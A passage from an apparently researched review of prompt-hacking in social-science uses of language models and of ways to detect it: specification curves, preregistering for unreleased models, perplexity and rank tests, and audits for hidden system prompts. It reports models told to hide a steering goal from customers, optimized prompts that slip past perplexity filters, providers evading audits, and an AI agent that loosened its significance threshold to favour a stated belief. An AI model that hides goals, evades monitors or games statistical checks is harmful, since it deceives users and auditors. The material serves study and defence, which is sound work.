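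Using a model in place of survey respondents involves even more choices. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, lists several, including which demographic details to give the model, whether to ask the questions together or one at a time, and whether to rescale the answers. Cummins tested 252 configurations, combining nine models with different settings, amounts of demographic detail and ways of presenting the questions. Each configuration simulated the same 85 people, who had already answered two psychological questionnaires. Configurations that did well on one measure of accuracy often did badly on another.

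The journal version of *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models* adds a test on a published study. Across 66 configurations, the correlation between patterns in the simulated and human answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher could therefore use the same study to argue either that simulated respondents are a good substitute for people or that they are a poor one. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, also found severe sensitivity to prompt wording when they had 18 models predict people's policy opinions.

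In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) use the title term for adjusting prompts until a model gives the desired output. They also coin "PARKing" (Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes) for changing the prompt until the results fit an existing hypothesis. They consider such adjustments worse than p-hacking in one respect, because statistical tests are neutral tools that people misuse, while a model has biases from its training. Even a prompt written in good faith can therefore give a distorted result. For most data analysis, their advice is "just don't do it".

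Kosch and Feger's opinion paper has no data, so it can't show how often prompt-hacking would succeed. They also put much of the blame on outputs that nobody can reproduce, but a prompt-hacked result can be easy to reproduce. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that a reader who runs the reported prompt on the reported model may get similar outputs, since the researcher chose the prompt because it produced them. Kosch and Feger's advice to avoid models also doesn't help people who study the models' own judgments.

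### How often a search for a result succeeds

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 published studies, on subjects such as political ideology, hate speech and misinformation, and collected 13 million labels from 18 models. Each task had five to seven prompts. Some came from earlier work, and others were paraphrases that OpenAI's o3 model wrote and the researchers reviewed.

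They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each stating that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, as in the manifesto example. They tested every hypothesis once with human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a combination as wrong if it missed a difference that the human labels showed, reversed the direction of that difference, or showed a difference that the human labels didn't.

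Even without anyone trying to manipulate the result, the error rate was about 31 percent for the strongest models and 50 percent for the smallest. Random labels would have had an error rate of 53 percent. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26 percent of the cases where the human labels did not.

Some of these errors are minor, because the estimates from human and model labels can be almost the same and still fall on opposite sides of the significance cutoff. When the two conclusions disagreed, the estimates were significantly different in only 58 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the model, so more than a third of the counted errors could be of this kind.

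A researcher who looks for a combination that gives a particular result is much more likely to get that result than one who picks a combination at random. At least one combination produced a significant difference for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. At least one hid a real difference in 98.1 percent of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3 percent. With only the seven strongest models, the rates were 69.7 percent for producing a false difference and 68.1 percent for hiding a real one.

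This search tries every combination in a small, fixed set of prompts and models, and its target is a statistical conclusion rather than an opinion. Baumann and colleagues say it needs only a handful of paraphrases, but the highest figures draw on 18 models with at least five prompts each, or about 90 combinations. Multiple testing alone would make such a search likely to succeed. With a 5 percent false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 99 percent in 90 independent tests and 83 percent in 35 (seven models with five prompts each). The real tests weren't independent because they all used the same texts, and the search succeeded somewhat less often.

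Researchers can now run this many tests cheaply. Using the two commercial models for the whole study cost about $520, although the open models also took much of the 11,000 hours of GPU time. Testing a single hypothesis would take only a small fraction of this. Researchers could also manipulate human labels, by choosing which annotators to hire or rewriting their instructions, but doing this repeatedly would be slow and expensive.

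The style of the prompt explained less than 1 percent of the variation in errors that the researchers could account for, so no style is reliably safer, whether short or detailed, with or without examples. The search still succeeds because the operator is looking for a wording whose mistakes happen to favor the target on one particular hypothesis.

Sometimes a prompt changes only the written conclusion. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes two AI agents that analyzed data and wrote up the results. Adding a stated belief to the prompt barely changed the estimates, but it reversed one agent's verdict on the hypothesis. In one run, that agent loosened its significance threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10. The other agent found significant positive effects less often than it did without the stated belief. A reader who saw only the first agent's verdict wouldn't know that its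 evidence was almost the same with or without the stated belief.

### Which choices move synthetic voters

A specification curve shows how much a result depends on such choices. Researchers list the defensible options for each choice, run the analysis with many or all combinations, and plot the results from lowest to highest. Below the curve, a chart shows which options produced each result.

In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh applied this method to models that play American voters. They varied the model, persona, question framing, system prompt style, temperature and number of examples. With six models, there were 2,592 possible combinations. They ran 600 of them on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running voter survey.

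To compare the choices, they calculated the share of the variation in answers that goes with each one:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between the averages for each option}}{\text{total variation}}$$

On gun control, the framing of the question had the largest share, at 0.160, compared with 0.065 for the model. On the other two questions, the model mattered most. A researcher who varies only the framing could therefore miss the most important choice on another question.

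The simulated Democrats and Republicans usually differed in the expected direction, in 95 percent of specifications on two questions and 83 percent on the third. But a researcher who wants a different result needs only one specification that doesn't show the expected gap. Ten specifications chosen at random would include at least one 84 percent of the time on the third question, and 40 percent of the time on each of the other two.

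Agreement across prompts also didn't make the answers accurate. On the questions the researchers considered well posed, the gap between the parties was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as in the real survey. A researcher could report hundreds of prompts that agree and still greatly exaggerate how polarized voters are.

Disclosing only the most influential choice wouldn't be enough either. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) plots 4,392 analyses that AI agents with different personas ran on survey data about immigration and welfare. No single analytical choice, such as which countries to include, separated the positive results from the negative ones. Prompt choices could also combine to affect the result.

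### Reporting every defensible prompt

One remedy is to write the list of prompts before running any of them, run the whole list or a random sample, and publish every result. Baumann and colleagues recommend doing this for models and settings as well as prompts. They also found that a search succeeds less often if the same result has to appear with at least two prompts or two models.

However, a long list can make a finding look robust when it isn't if the researcher chooses the list after seeing the results. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to give estimates close to a number mentioned beforehand. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that all showed anchoring and present their agreement as a robustness check,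 even though most of the other versions gave different results.

Even an honest list covers only some of the possible wordings. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) notes that comparing prompts finds only the best of a limited set that reflects the researcher's intuitions. It would help if someone with no stake in the result wrote the list, but that person would also have to decide which wordings are defensible.

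Vaccaro wants researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. Trying 15 wordings while developing an experiment can be legitimate, but readers need to know that to interpret the result. Disclosure still depends on honesty, because an extra run takes seconds and costs pennies, and readers can't detect an unreported one from the published paper.

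### Checking against human labels

When people can label the texts reliably, their labels provide a check that doesn't depend on the choice of prompt. Suppose a model labels 40 percent of a collection as hostile. In a random sample of 500 of those texts, the model labels 42 percent as hostile and people label 35 percent. The model's rate is 7 points too high in the sample, so subtracting 7 points gives a corrected estimate of 33 percent for the whole collection. A prompt that makes the model label more texts as hostile would also tend to increase the correction.

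Baumann and colleagues tested more elaborate versions of this method. One of them lowered false positives to the intended 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels. But such corrections can make the estimates less precise, and the share of real differences that the analysis missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave about 10 percent false positives. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall error rate was about 20 percent, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

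Showing that a model usually agrees with people is a weaker check. On some tasks, models had accuracy scores of about 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions about half the time. A few mistakes can create a false difference between two groups if most of them occur in one group. Agreement is also often below 0.93. In *Much Ado about Prompting* (2026), models that received codebooks written for human annotators agreed with the human labels 82 to 88 percent of the time.

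Thomas and colleagues object that correction doesn't stop p-hacking. Each corrected estimate may be valid by itself, but a researcher can still compute many of them and report the most convenient one. To prevent this, the researcher would have to commit to a prompt in advance or report every corrected result.

### Preregistering for a model that nobody can test yet

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before collecting the data. It works well in studies of people because the researcher can't see the answers in advance. With a model that is already available, a researcher can run the study privately, find a prompt that produces the desired result and then preregister it.

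Thomas and colleagues therefore propose collecting the data from a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher first develops the prompt, settings and analysis on current models, then preregisters them along with a rule for which future models are eligible. When the first eligible model is released, the researcher runs the fixed analysis on it. The new model serves as a held-out test, because the researcher can't try different wordings on it beforehand and choose the one that works best.

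They tested the idea on two tasks where the correct result was known. In one, models labeled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The researchers assumed people wrote all of them, since the reviews predate widely available chatbots. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in 100 pairs of food logs from consecutive days. In the full dataset, the second day was lower half the time. The researchers used 20 models and 11 configurations, some with slanted instructions and others with different settings or several items per prompt. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if its result was at least 3 percentage points above the correct rate.

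The last two rows of the table show what the researcher could achieve by searching for a configuration on one model and then having to use it on the next.

| | Peer reviews | Food logs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rate | 0% | 50% |
| Rate that counted as a hack | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Usable results that counted as hacks | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| Models with at least one hack | 12 of 19 (63%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
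| Hacks that also worked on the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

The protocol would have blocked 73.9 percent of the hacks on peer reviews and 72.7 percent of those on food logs. The researchers also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. Seven configurations had worked on GPT-5.4, the last model before that date, but six of them failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model afterward.

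These results are better evidence that the protocol filters out lucky results than that it stops a prompt that has a strong effect. A model that guessed at random on 100 food logs would reach 53 percent about 31 percent of the time. Configurations that had worked on one model worked on the next model 27 percent of the time, barely above the 24 percent for all configurations. Only two of the 184 results reached 59 percent, the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, so most of the food log hacks were probably flukes. The peer review hacks carried over at about twice the overall rate, so some of those configurations probably had a real effect.

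None of the configurations came from an automated optimizer, which could search for a wording that works on many models at once. Thomas and colleagues did test simpler strategies, such as choosing the configuration with the largest effect on the current model or the one that had worked most often so far. These still failed at least 60 percent of the time. Within a single provider's models, at least half of the hacks failed, but these groups were small.

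The protocol also has to confirm real differences. To check this, the researchers resampled the food logs to create real differences of various sizes. Tests on the next model confirmed them about as often as repeat tests on the original model did.

The main drawback is the wait for a new model. For someone who preregistered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait was 10.3 days and the average was 14.5. The researcher also has to accept a model they haven't tried. They can set limits in advance on price, benchmark scores and invalid replies, but the new model may still fail. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, gave no usable results on the food logs.

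Waiting for a new model without preregistering the prompt offers little protection. Four of the six models released after the researchers' preregistration had at least one configuration that worked as a hack, so a researcher who could search again on a new model would often succeed. A researcher could also preregister many prompts and report only the one that worked, though this is harder to hide in registries that flag near-duplicates or eventually make every entry public. Company employees and early testers could also tune a prompt on a model before its release, so a stricter rule would exclude anyone with early access.

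A new model can also share the biases of current models. If every model mistakes formal writing for AI writing, a false result could pass the test even without prompt-hacking. Human labels could reveal that error, so they work best alongside preregistration for a new model, which prevents the researcher from choosing a lucky prompt.

### A model's own moral verdicts

These results apply only partly when the model's opinion is itself the finding, as in a paper that reports whether a model approves of euthanasia. Baumann and colleagues note that different configurations can produce different conclusions whether or not the human labels are correct. The same kind of search can therefore work on moral questions, but the success rates they report don't predict how often it will. They measured differences between groups of texts, while a model's verdict on a single moral question may be so firm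 that no acceptable wording changes it.

Their error rates don't carry over to moral dilemmas, because an error rate can only be calculated against correct answers. People's labels for a dilemma show what those people think, which doesn't settle whether the act is right. Human answers can still be used to check a narrower claim, such as that a model's moral views match those of American adults.

Statistical significance is also less informative for a model's own verdicts. A collection of manifestos has a limited number of sentences, but a researcher can ask a model the same question as often as they like. If it answers "yes" in 550 of 1,000 replies, the result is more than three standard errors above half, even though the replies are almost evenly split. More replies give a more precise estimate of the "yes" rate for that wording, but they don't show how the rate would change with another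 wording.

Specification curves work well for prompts because they don't require a correct answer. A researcher can report the share of defensible wordings that lead to each verdict and show which changes in wording affect it. If 70 percent of the wordings produce approval of an act, that figure describes the model's answers to those wordings, not the probability that the act is right.

A preregistered test on the next model is a fair way to check a claim that language models in general approve of an act. If the claim is about one model, a different verdict from its successor could mean only that the two models differ. For a claim like that, the researcher could instead preregister a rule for drawing new wordings from a list that someone else wrote, then run those wordings on the original model. Vaccaro points out that behavioral experiments on models have no standard test set to hold out,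 so the researcher has to create one.

A model that gives the same verdict under every rewording could also be missing something. Cummins describes an experiment by Schröder and colleagues (2025), who altered the meaning of moral scenarios with small changes. People's ratings changed, but the models' ratings stayed nearly the same. A test of moral verdicts therefore needs some changes that should affect the answer and some that shouldn't.

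## How to tell afterward that a wording was selected

Preregistration and specification curves depend on the cooperation of whoever chooses the prompt. An outsider who suspects that the operator searched for a wording has to work with whatever evidence is available. The operator may have published the prompt and the answer together, or the outsider may have only the answer, from a screenshot or a customer's complaint. Sometimes the outsider can send new questions to the service that gave the answer but can't see its system prompt.

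### Signs in the text of the prompt

If the auditor has the prompt, the simplest check is its perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a prompt of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \Pr[x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}]\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. The gibberish from greedy coordinate gradient search has high perplexity. If a 40-token question has a perplexity of 20, adding ten tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 60,000 raises it to about 99. Some tests also compute perplexity over short stretches of text, so that a few strange tokens can't go unnoticed in a long, normal prompt.

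Perplexity filters don't catch ordinary synonyms. Suppose an operator replaces one word of a 40-token question with a synonym that is ten times less likely, and the probabilities of the other words stay the same. The question's perplexity rises from 20 to 21.2. Questions that nobody has optimized differ from one another by much more than that, so a threshold strict enough to catch the swap would flag many of them too. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) says perplexity filters will probably work only on unreadable text, and warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and math.

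An optimizer can also reward candidate prompts for reading like natural prose. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) tested whether perplexity can detect such text. They compared 1,012 normal prompts with 1,012 harmful requests, each containing a string added by one of five types of optimizer. On Llama 2 7B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46. AUROC is the probability that a test gives a random altered prompt a higher score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. This result was almost inevitable because the researchers had chosen normal prompts whose perplexity matched that of the more fluent attacks. Perplexity would probably do better if the normal prompts were everyday questions.

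Their own test reached 0.88. At each token, it measures the model's uncertainty about what comes next and expresses it as a deviation $Z_t$ from the typical level in the system prompt. It then keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

The test raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. One uncertain spot adds little to the total, but a long run of them can push it past the threshold. On Llama 2 7B, about 80 percent of the alarms came inside the added string. The test suits attacks that come in one block. The synonyms in Lin and colleagues' prompts are scattered through an otherwise normal question, so the total would probably drop back between them.

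### Comparing the prompt with fresh paraphrases

An auditor can instead examine what the prompt does. Suppose a columnist reports that a model answered "yes" to "Should the city reclaim its center from cars?" The auditor has someone write 99 neutral paraphrases and runs all 100 wordings 50 times each. The columnist's wording gets 46 "yes" answers, and the paraphrases get between 12 and 41. If the columnist's wording were an ordinary member of the set, each of the 100 wordings would be equally likely to come first, so it would do so with a chance of 1 in 100. In general, if $b$ of $n$ paraphrases yield the target verdict at least as often as the suspect wording, the p-value is

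$$p = \frac{1+b}{n+1}$$

The 5,000 replies would cost roughly $7 at GPT-6 Sol's list price if the model answers briefly.

This result is good evidence that the wording is unusual, but it doesn't show that anyone searched for it. The columnist may dislike cars and have written "reclaim" on the first try. Among ordinary wordings that nobody searched for, one in 100 will also come first by luck. The probability that a top-ranked wording came from a search therefore depends on how common searches are. Suppose one in ten of the prompts an auditor checks was picked by a search over 200 paraphrases, and the rest are ordinary. About 88 percent of the prompts that come first would then have come from a search. If only one in 100 prompts came from a search, the figure would be about 40 percent. Drafts or a log of the operator's calls to the model would be much more direct evidence.

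The test also misses small searches. If an operator kept the best of $K$ paraphrases and the auditor draws $n$ more from the same source, each of the $K+n$ wordings is equally likely to be the best. The operator's choice therefore ranks first with probability $K/(K+n)$. The table uses 99 fresh paraphrases and assumes that the operator and the auditor both measure every wording's rate exactly.

| Wordings the operator tried | Chance that the chosen one beats all 99 | Chance that it ranks in the top five of 100 |
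|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1% | 5% |
| 8 | 7% | 33% |
| 50 | 34% | 87% |
| 200 | 67% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 91% | over 99% |

Flagging a wording that ranks anywhere in the top five, rather than only first, catches far more searches but produces five times as many false alarms. The winner's curse makes detection harder because the chosen wording may have scored well by chance and be average on a retest. Such a wording would also fail a held-out test, so the auditor can at least show that the published verdict doesn't replicate.

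Selection is easier to detect across several prompts from the same operator than in a single prompt. The best of eight wordings beats, on average, 89 percent of fresh paraphrases, which is unremarkable for one prompt. An average of 89 percent over 20 unrelated prompts would be about six standard errors above the 50 percent expected from ordinary wordings. An operator who habitually writes slanted questions could also produce that result. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) applies similar reasoning to live services. According to *DiFR* (2025), that test ranks one reply from the service against about 100 from a trusted copy of the model, for each of many prompts. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

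The test is unlikely to detect selection when the target verdict is already common under ordinary wordings. If a model answers "yes" 95 percent of the time to a typical paraphrase, about eight of the 99 paraphrases will produce "yes" in all 50 replies by chance. Even a wording that always produces "yes" would tie with them and have a p-value of about 0.09. More replies would separate the rates, but the search would have raised the rate of "yes" by only five percentage points. The test works best when the target verdict is rare under ordinary wordings, which is also when a selected prompt misleads readers most.

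The choice of paraphrases matters as much as their number. An auditor who wants to accuse someone could pick paraphrases that rarely yield the verdict. Someone with no stake in the result should therefore write them in advance, as with a researcher's list of prompts. For their baseline, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used questions from national election surveys in Britain, the United States and Australia, which they consider the closest available thing to neutral wording. Loaded terms and premises had a significant effect in all 40 of their comparisons across models and answer formats, and 38 remained significant when they allowed for similarities between questions on the same topic. A few loaded terms in the auditor's paraphrases could therefore distort the result.

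Research has found that telling a model about the user's politics can move its answers toward the user's side. An auditor who sees only the final question could therefore judge its wording ordinary and miss the earlier text that produced the verdict.

Sampling settings seem to matter less than the prompt. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave small open models two political questionnaires with ten different prompts. The choice of prompt had a significant effect on most scores, while temperature had none.

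A difference in answers between a suspect wording and one neutral wording isn't enough to show that the suspect wording was selected. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) provides a test of whether changing the input alters a model's outputs by more than ordinary randomness. With enough replies, such a test would find a difference between many pairs of honest wordings. The rank test avoids this problem by comparing the suspect wording with the whole spread of alternatives.

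An auditor can run a check that takes less work by reversing the question's slant. If a model's answer describes a reform as a failure when the prompt asks why it failed, the auditor can ask why it succeeded. If the new answer describes the reform as a success, the verdict came from the question's wording.

### When only the answer survives

The text of a single answer rarely shows whether it came from a selected wording, a hidden instruction, or an ordinary question that someone reran until the model gave the desired reply.

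In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied hidden instructions, which should be easier to trace than a neutral-looking question because they specify what the model should promote. They gave 15 models 540 everyday decisions with two options, such as taking a travel voucher or a refund. They recorded which option each model recommended on its own, then added a system prompt instruction to steer the customer to the other one. The models sometimes pushed that other option without the instruction too, so the researchers trained classifiers on replies from nine open-weight models to distinguish instructed pushes from uninstructed ones.

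When the instruction stated the goal openly, the classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.95 on the open-weight models. When it also told the model to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, the AUROC fell to 0.61, and to 0.53 on closed models that the classifiers hadn't seen in training. When the model had to give only plain facts, the AUROC was 0.48. Two people read 50 replies, some from models with a hidden goal and some from models with none, and classified 56 and 66 percent of them correctly.

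With an instruction to hide the goal, open-weight models pushed the operator's desired option in 26 percent of replies, down from 54 percent without it. Classifiers detected replies that used the customer's distress or lack of money as pressure with an AUROC of about 0.9, whether or not the model had that instruction. An auditor may therefore be able to show that an answer is manipulative without knowing who made it manipulative.

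Training the classifiers on several styles of instruction raised the AUROC for detecting hidden goals in closed models from 0.53 to 0.84. Most of this gain came from training examples in which the model was hiding a goal. An auditor could try the same approach on selected wordings by running searches on an open model and training a classifier on the answers, but nobody appears to have published a test of this. As a simpler remedy for hidden commercial goals, Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms require operators to register them.

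### Testing for a hidden system prompt

An auditor who can query a live service can compare many replies instead of judging from one. In *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025), Levin and colleagues introduced a test of whether a service uses a particular system prompt. *Don't Change My View* applies it to political and religious slant. The auditor collects several replies to each question under two system prompts, or from one service on two dates. A model converts each reply into an embedding. The auditor then averages the embeddings in each group and measures how similar the two averages are. A program shuffles the replies to each question between the groups many times, repeating the calculation after each shuffle. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles produce groups at least as dissimilar as the original ones, the auditor concludes that the prompts differ.

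The researchers used five general questions per experiment, on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Across all experiments, the test missed the difference in 10 of 454 comparisons of different system prompts (2.2 percent) and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons of identical prompts (2.6 percent). Some slanted prompts described a quiet believer in a conspiracy theory and told the model not to state the belief. The test detected nearly all of these too, although the questions were about broader issues such as inequality and education.

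The perfect score for Grok 4 comes from a narrow test. All 37 comparisons of different prompts used the same edited prompt, which mentioned conservative or Christian values in several places. A single subtle line might be harder to detect.

A positive result also doesn't show that the service has become more slanted. Even typing errors in a system prompt can set off the test, so the auditor still has to score the replies for stance. An auditor who ran the test every day at the 5 percent level would also expect about 18 false alarms a year from a service that never changed. To identify a particular prompt, the auditor needs its text and access to the same model, as reporters had when they replayed Grok's published prompts.

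### Telling a new prompt from a new model

When a service's answers change, the company may have edited the system prompt or replaced the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test for altered models. The test compares a service's replies with those from a trusted copy of the model, position by position, to see whether replies from different sources match less often than replies from the same source. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, its median detection rate for compressed or watermarked versions of a model was 77.4 percent. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models. Testing each service cost less than $1.

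A hidden system prompt can also make a test report a different model when the model hasn't changed. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept five small models unchanged and added one of three system messages. It also tried its own test, which ignores the text of the replies and compares how often the model picks each of several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs. The table shows how many of the five models each test wrongly identified as a different model.

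| Test | A single space | "You are a helpful assistant." | A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Tool choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Over all three messages, the false alarm rates were 67, 53 and 7 percent. False alarms are mistakes for someone who wants to know which model a service runs, but they can help an auditor looking for a hidden prompt. If the text of the replies has changed and the tool choices haven't, a new system prompt is a more likely explanation than a new model. The tool test caught every substitution among 630 pairs of different models, and a full run takes 1,000 queries and costs less than $1.

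A service's own token count can also help, because if the service reports more input tokens than the auditor sent, someone has added text. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 services and found that 44 percent didn't match the model's official format. They ran the three tests on nine services, five of which had extra tokens. Gao and colleagues' test flagged all five, while the tool test flagged only the one with the most extra tokens, about 25. But Gao and colleagues' test also flagged three of the four services with no extra tokens, so extra tokens combined with a flag from that test are only a hint. Three of the five services had just one extra token, too little for a political instruction.

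These methods need a trusted version of the model for comparison. An auditor checking a reseller can use the developer's own service. If the auditor suspects the developer, they may only be able to compare the service with itself at an earlier date.

Frequent checks have to be cheap. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts that leave a model almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. At temperature zero, even a tiny change to the model can then make it produce the same one every time. To find such prompts, their program sends very short inputs three times each and keeps those whose three outputs are not all the same. It records 50 replies to each of five such prompts, and later checks need only three replies to each.

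This method had an AUROC of 0.9 on deliberately altered versions of nine open models, and hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Gao and colleagues' test would cost $67 a year to come close to that AUROC. Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a provider's public announcement. The controlled tests changed the models' weights, not their system prompts, so it is less clear how reliably the method would catch an edit like xAI's. A daily check would have had only a two-thirds chance of falling within the 16 hours that Grok's old instructions were live, while hourly checks would have had many chances to catch them.

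A company that expects an audit can try to evade it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* considers providers that send only some requests to a different model, so its test uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic. A service with a political slant could likewise recognize well-known survey questions and answer those neutrally. Auditors can make this harder by writing new questions in the style of real users.

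### Audits with paired and slanted prompts

Auditors look for a slant that was there from the start by comparing a model's answers to questions that lean in opposite directions. Monitoring for changes can't reveal this kind of slant. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* describes two such audits by developers. OpenAI's uses about 500 prompts with five degrees of slant and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic's uses paired prompts that request arguments for opposing positions. Both use single questions with no earlier conversation.

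The paper's own audit varies the user instead. In 7,500 conversations with six assistants, scripted users revealed their politics in small talk before asking about a topic. On abortion, GPT's position shifted toward each user's, while Google's Gemma declined to take a position with any user. Claude took a position with 35 percent of strongly conservative users and almost no one else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six assistants took the same position with every kind of user. An audit from a blank account could miss differences like those on abortion.

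Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, paired topics such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan, and asked for positive and negative texts about each. GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when asked to criticize Christianity, but when asked to criticize Islam, it declined to attack a whole religion and criticized particular laws and movements instead. A reader who saw only one of these answers might find it reasonable.

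The first measure, sentiment consistency, scores whether a model uses similar rhetoric for both sides, such as the same number of caveats. The second, helpfulness consistency, scores how fully the model answers. A model can do well on the first by hedging everything, and on the second by enthusiastically arguing whatever the user asks for. The second measure averages scores for individual answers, so despite its name it mostly reflects how willing a model is to help.

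Paired topics are never exactly equivalent. Two presidents, for example, have different records, so an honest writer would criticize them differently. A large difference on one pair is therefore weak evidence of bias, while a consistent tilt across dozens of pairs is much stronger evidence. Even then, the audit can't show whether the tilt comes from training, a system prompt or both.

### Training models to be consistent

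Developers can also try to leave a search less to find. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on prompts and learns to produce the replies that score highest. They used about 500 prompts for each of their two measures. For balance, Gemini 3.1 Pro placed each reply on a scale from 1 to 5 between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and the reward was highest in the middle. The researchers multiplied this by a score for helpfulness:

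$$r = r_{\text{balance}} \times r_{\text{helpfulness}}$$

Because of the multiplication, a broken or useless reply gets no reward, however balanced it is. On a separate set of prompts, the model was rewarded directly for full answers. GPT-5.5 judged the final results so that the model couldn't do well just by suiting the judge used in training.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
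|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The trained model beat every leading model in the comparison on both measures, despite being much smaller. Training and evaluation used the same list of manipulation techniques, so some of the gain may be specific to that list. But the model also improved on a different kind of test, which infers from a series of choices how much a model values the lives of different groups. Its valuations became more equal across race, religion and political orientation.

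It is less clear how much this training would hinder a search for a wording. The training rewards a model for treating two opposing topics similarly, while the search depends on the model giving different verdicts when the same question is worded differently. A model could describe gun control and gun rights equally fairly and still change its verdict when a question uses one side's terms. The emphasis on helpfulness could even make it easier for an operator to get a one-sided text by asking for it openly.

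Nobody appears to have run a prompt search against a model trained this way. A direct test would run the same optimizer with the same budget on the model before and after training, then compare how often the best wording from each search produces the target verdict in newly sampled replies.
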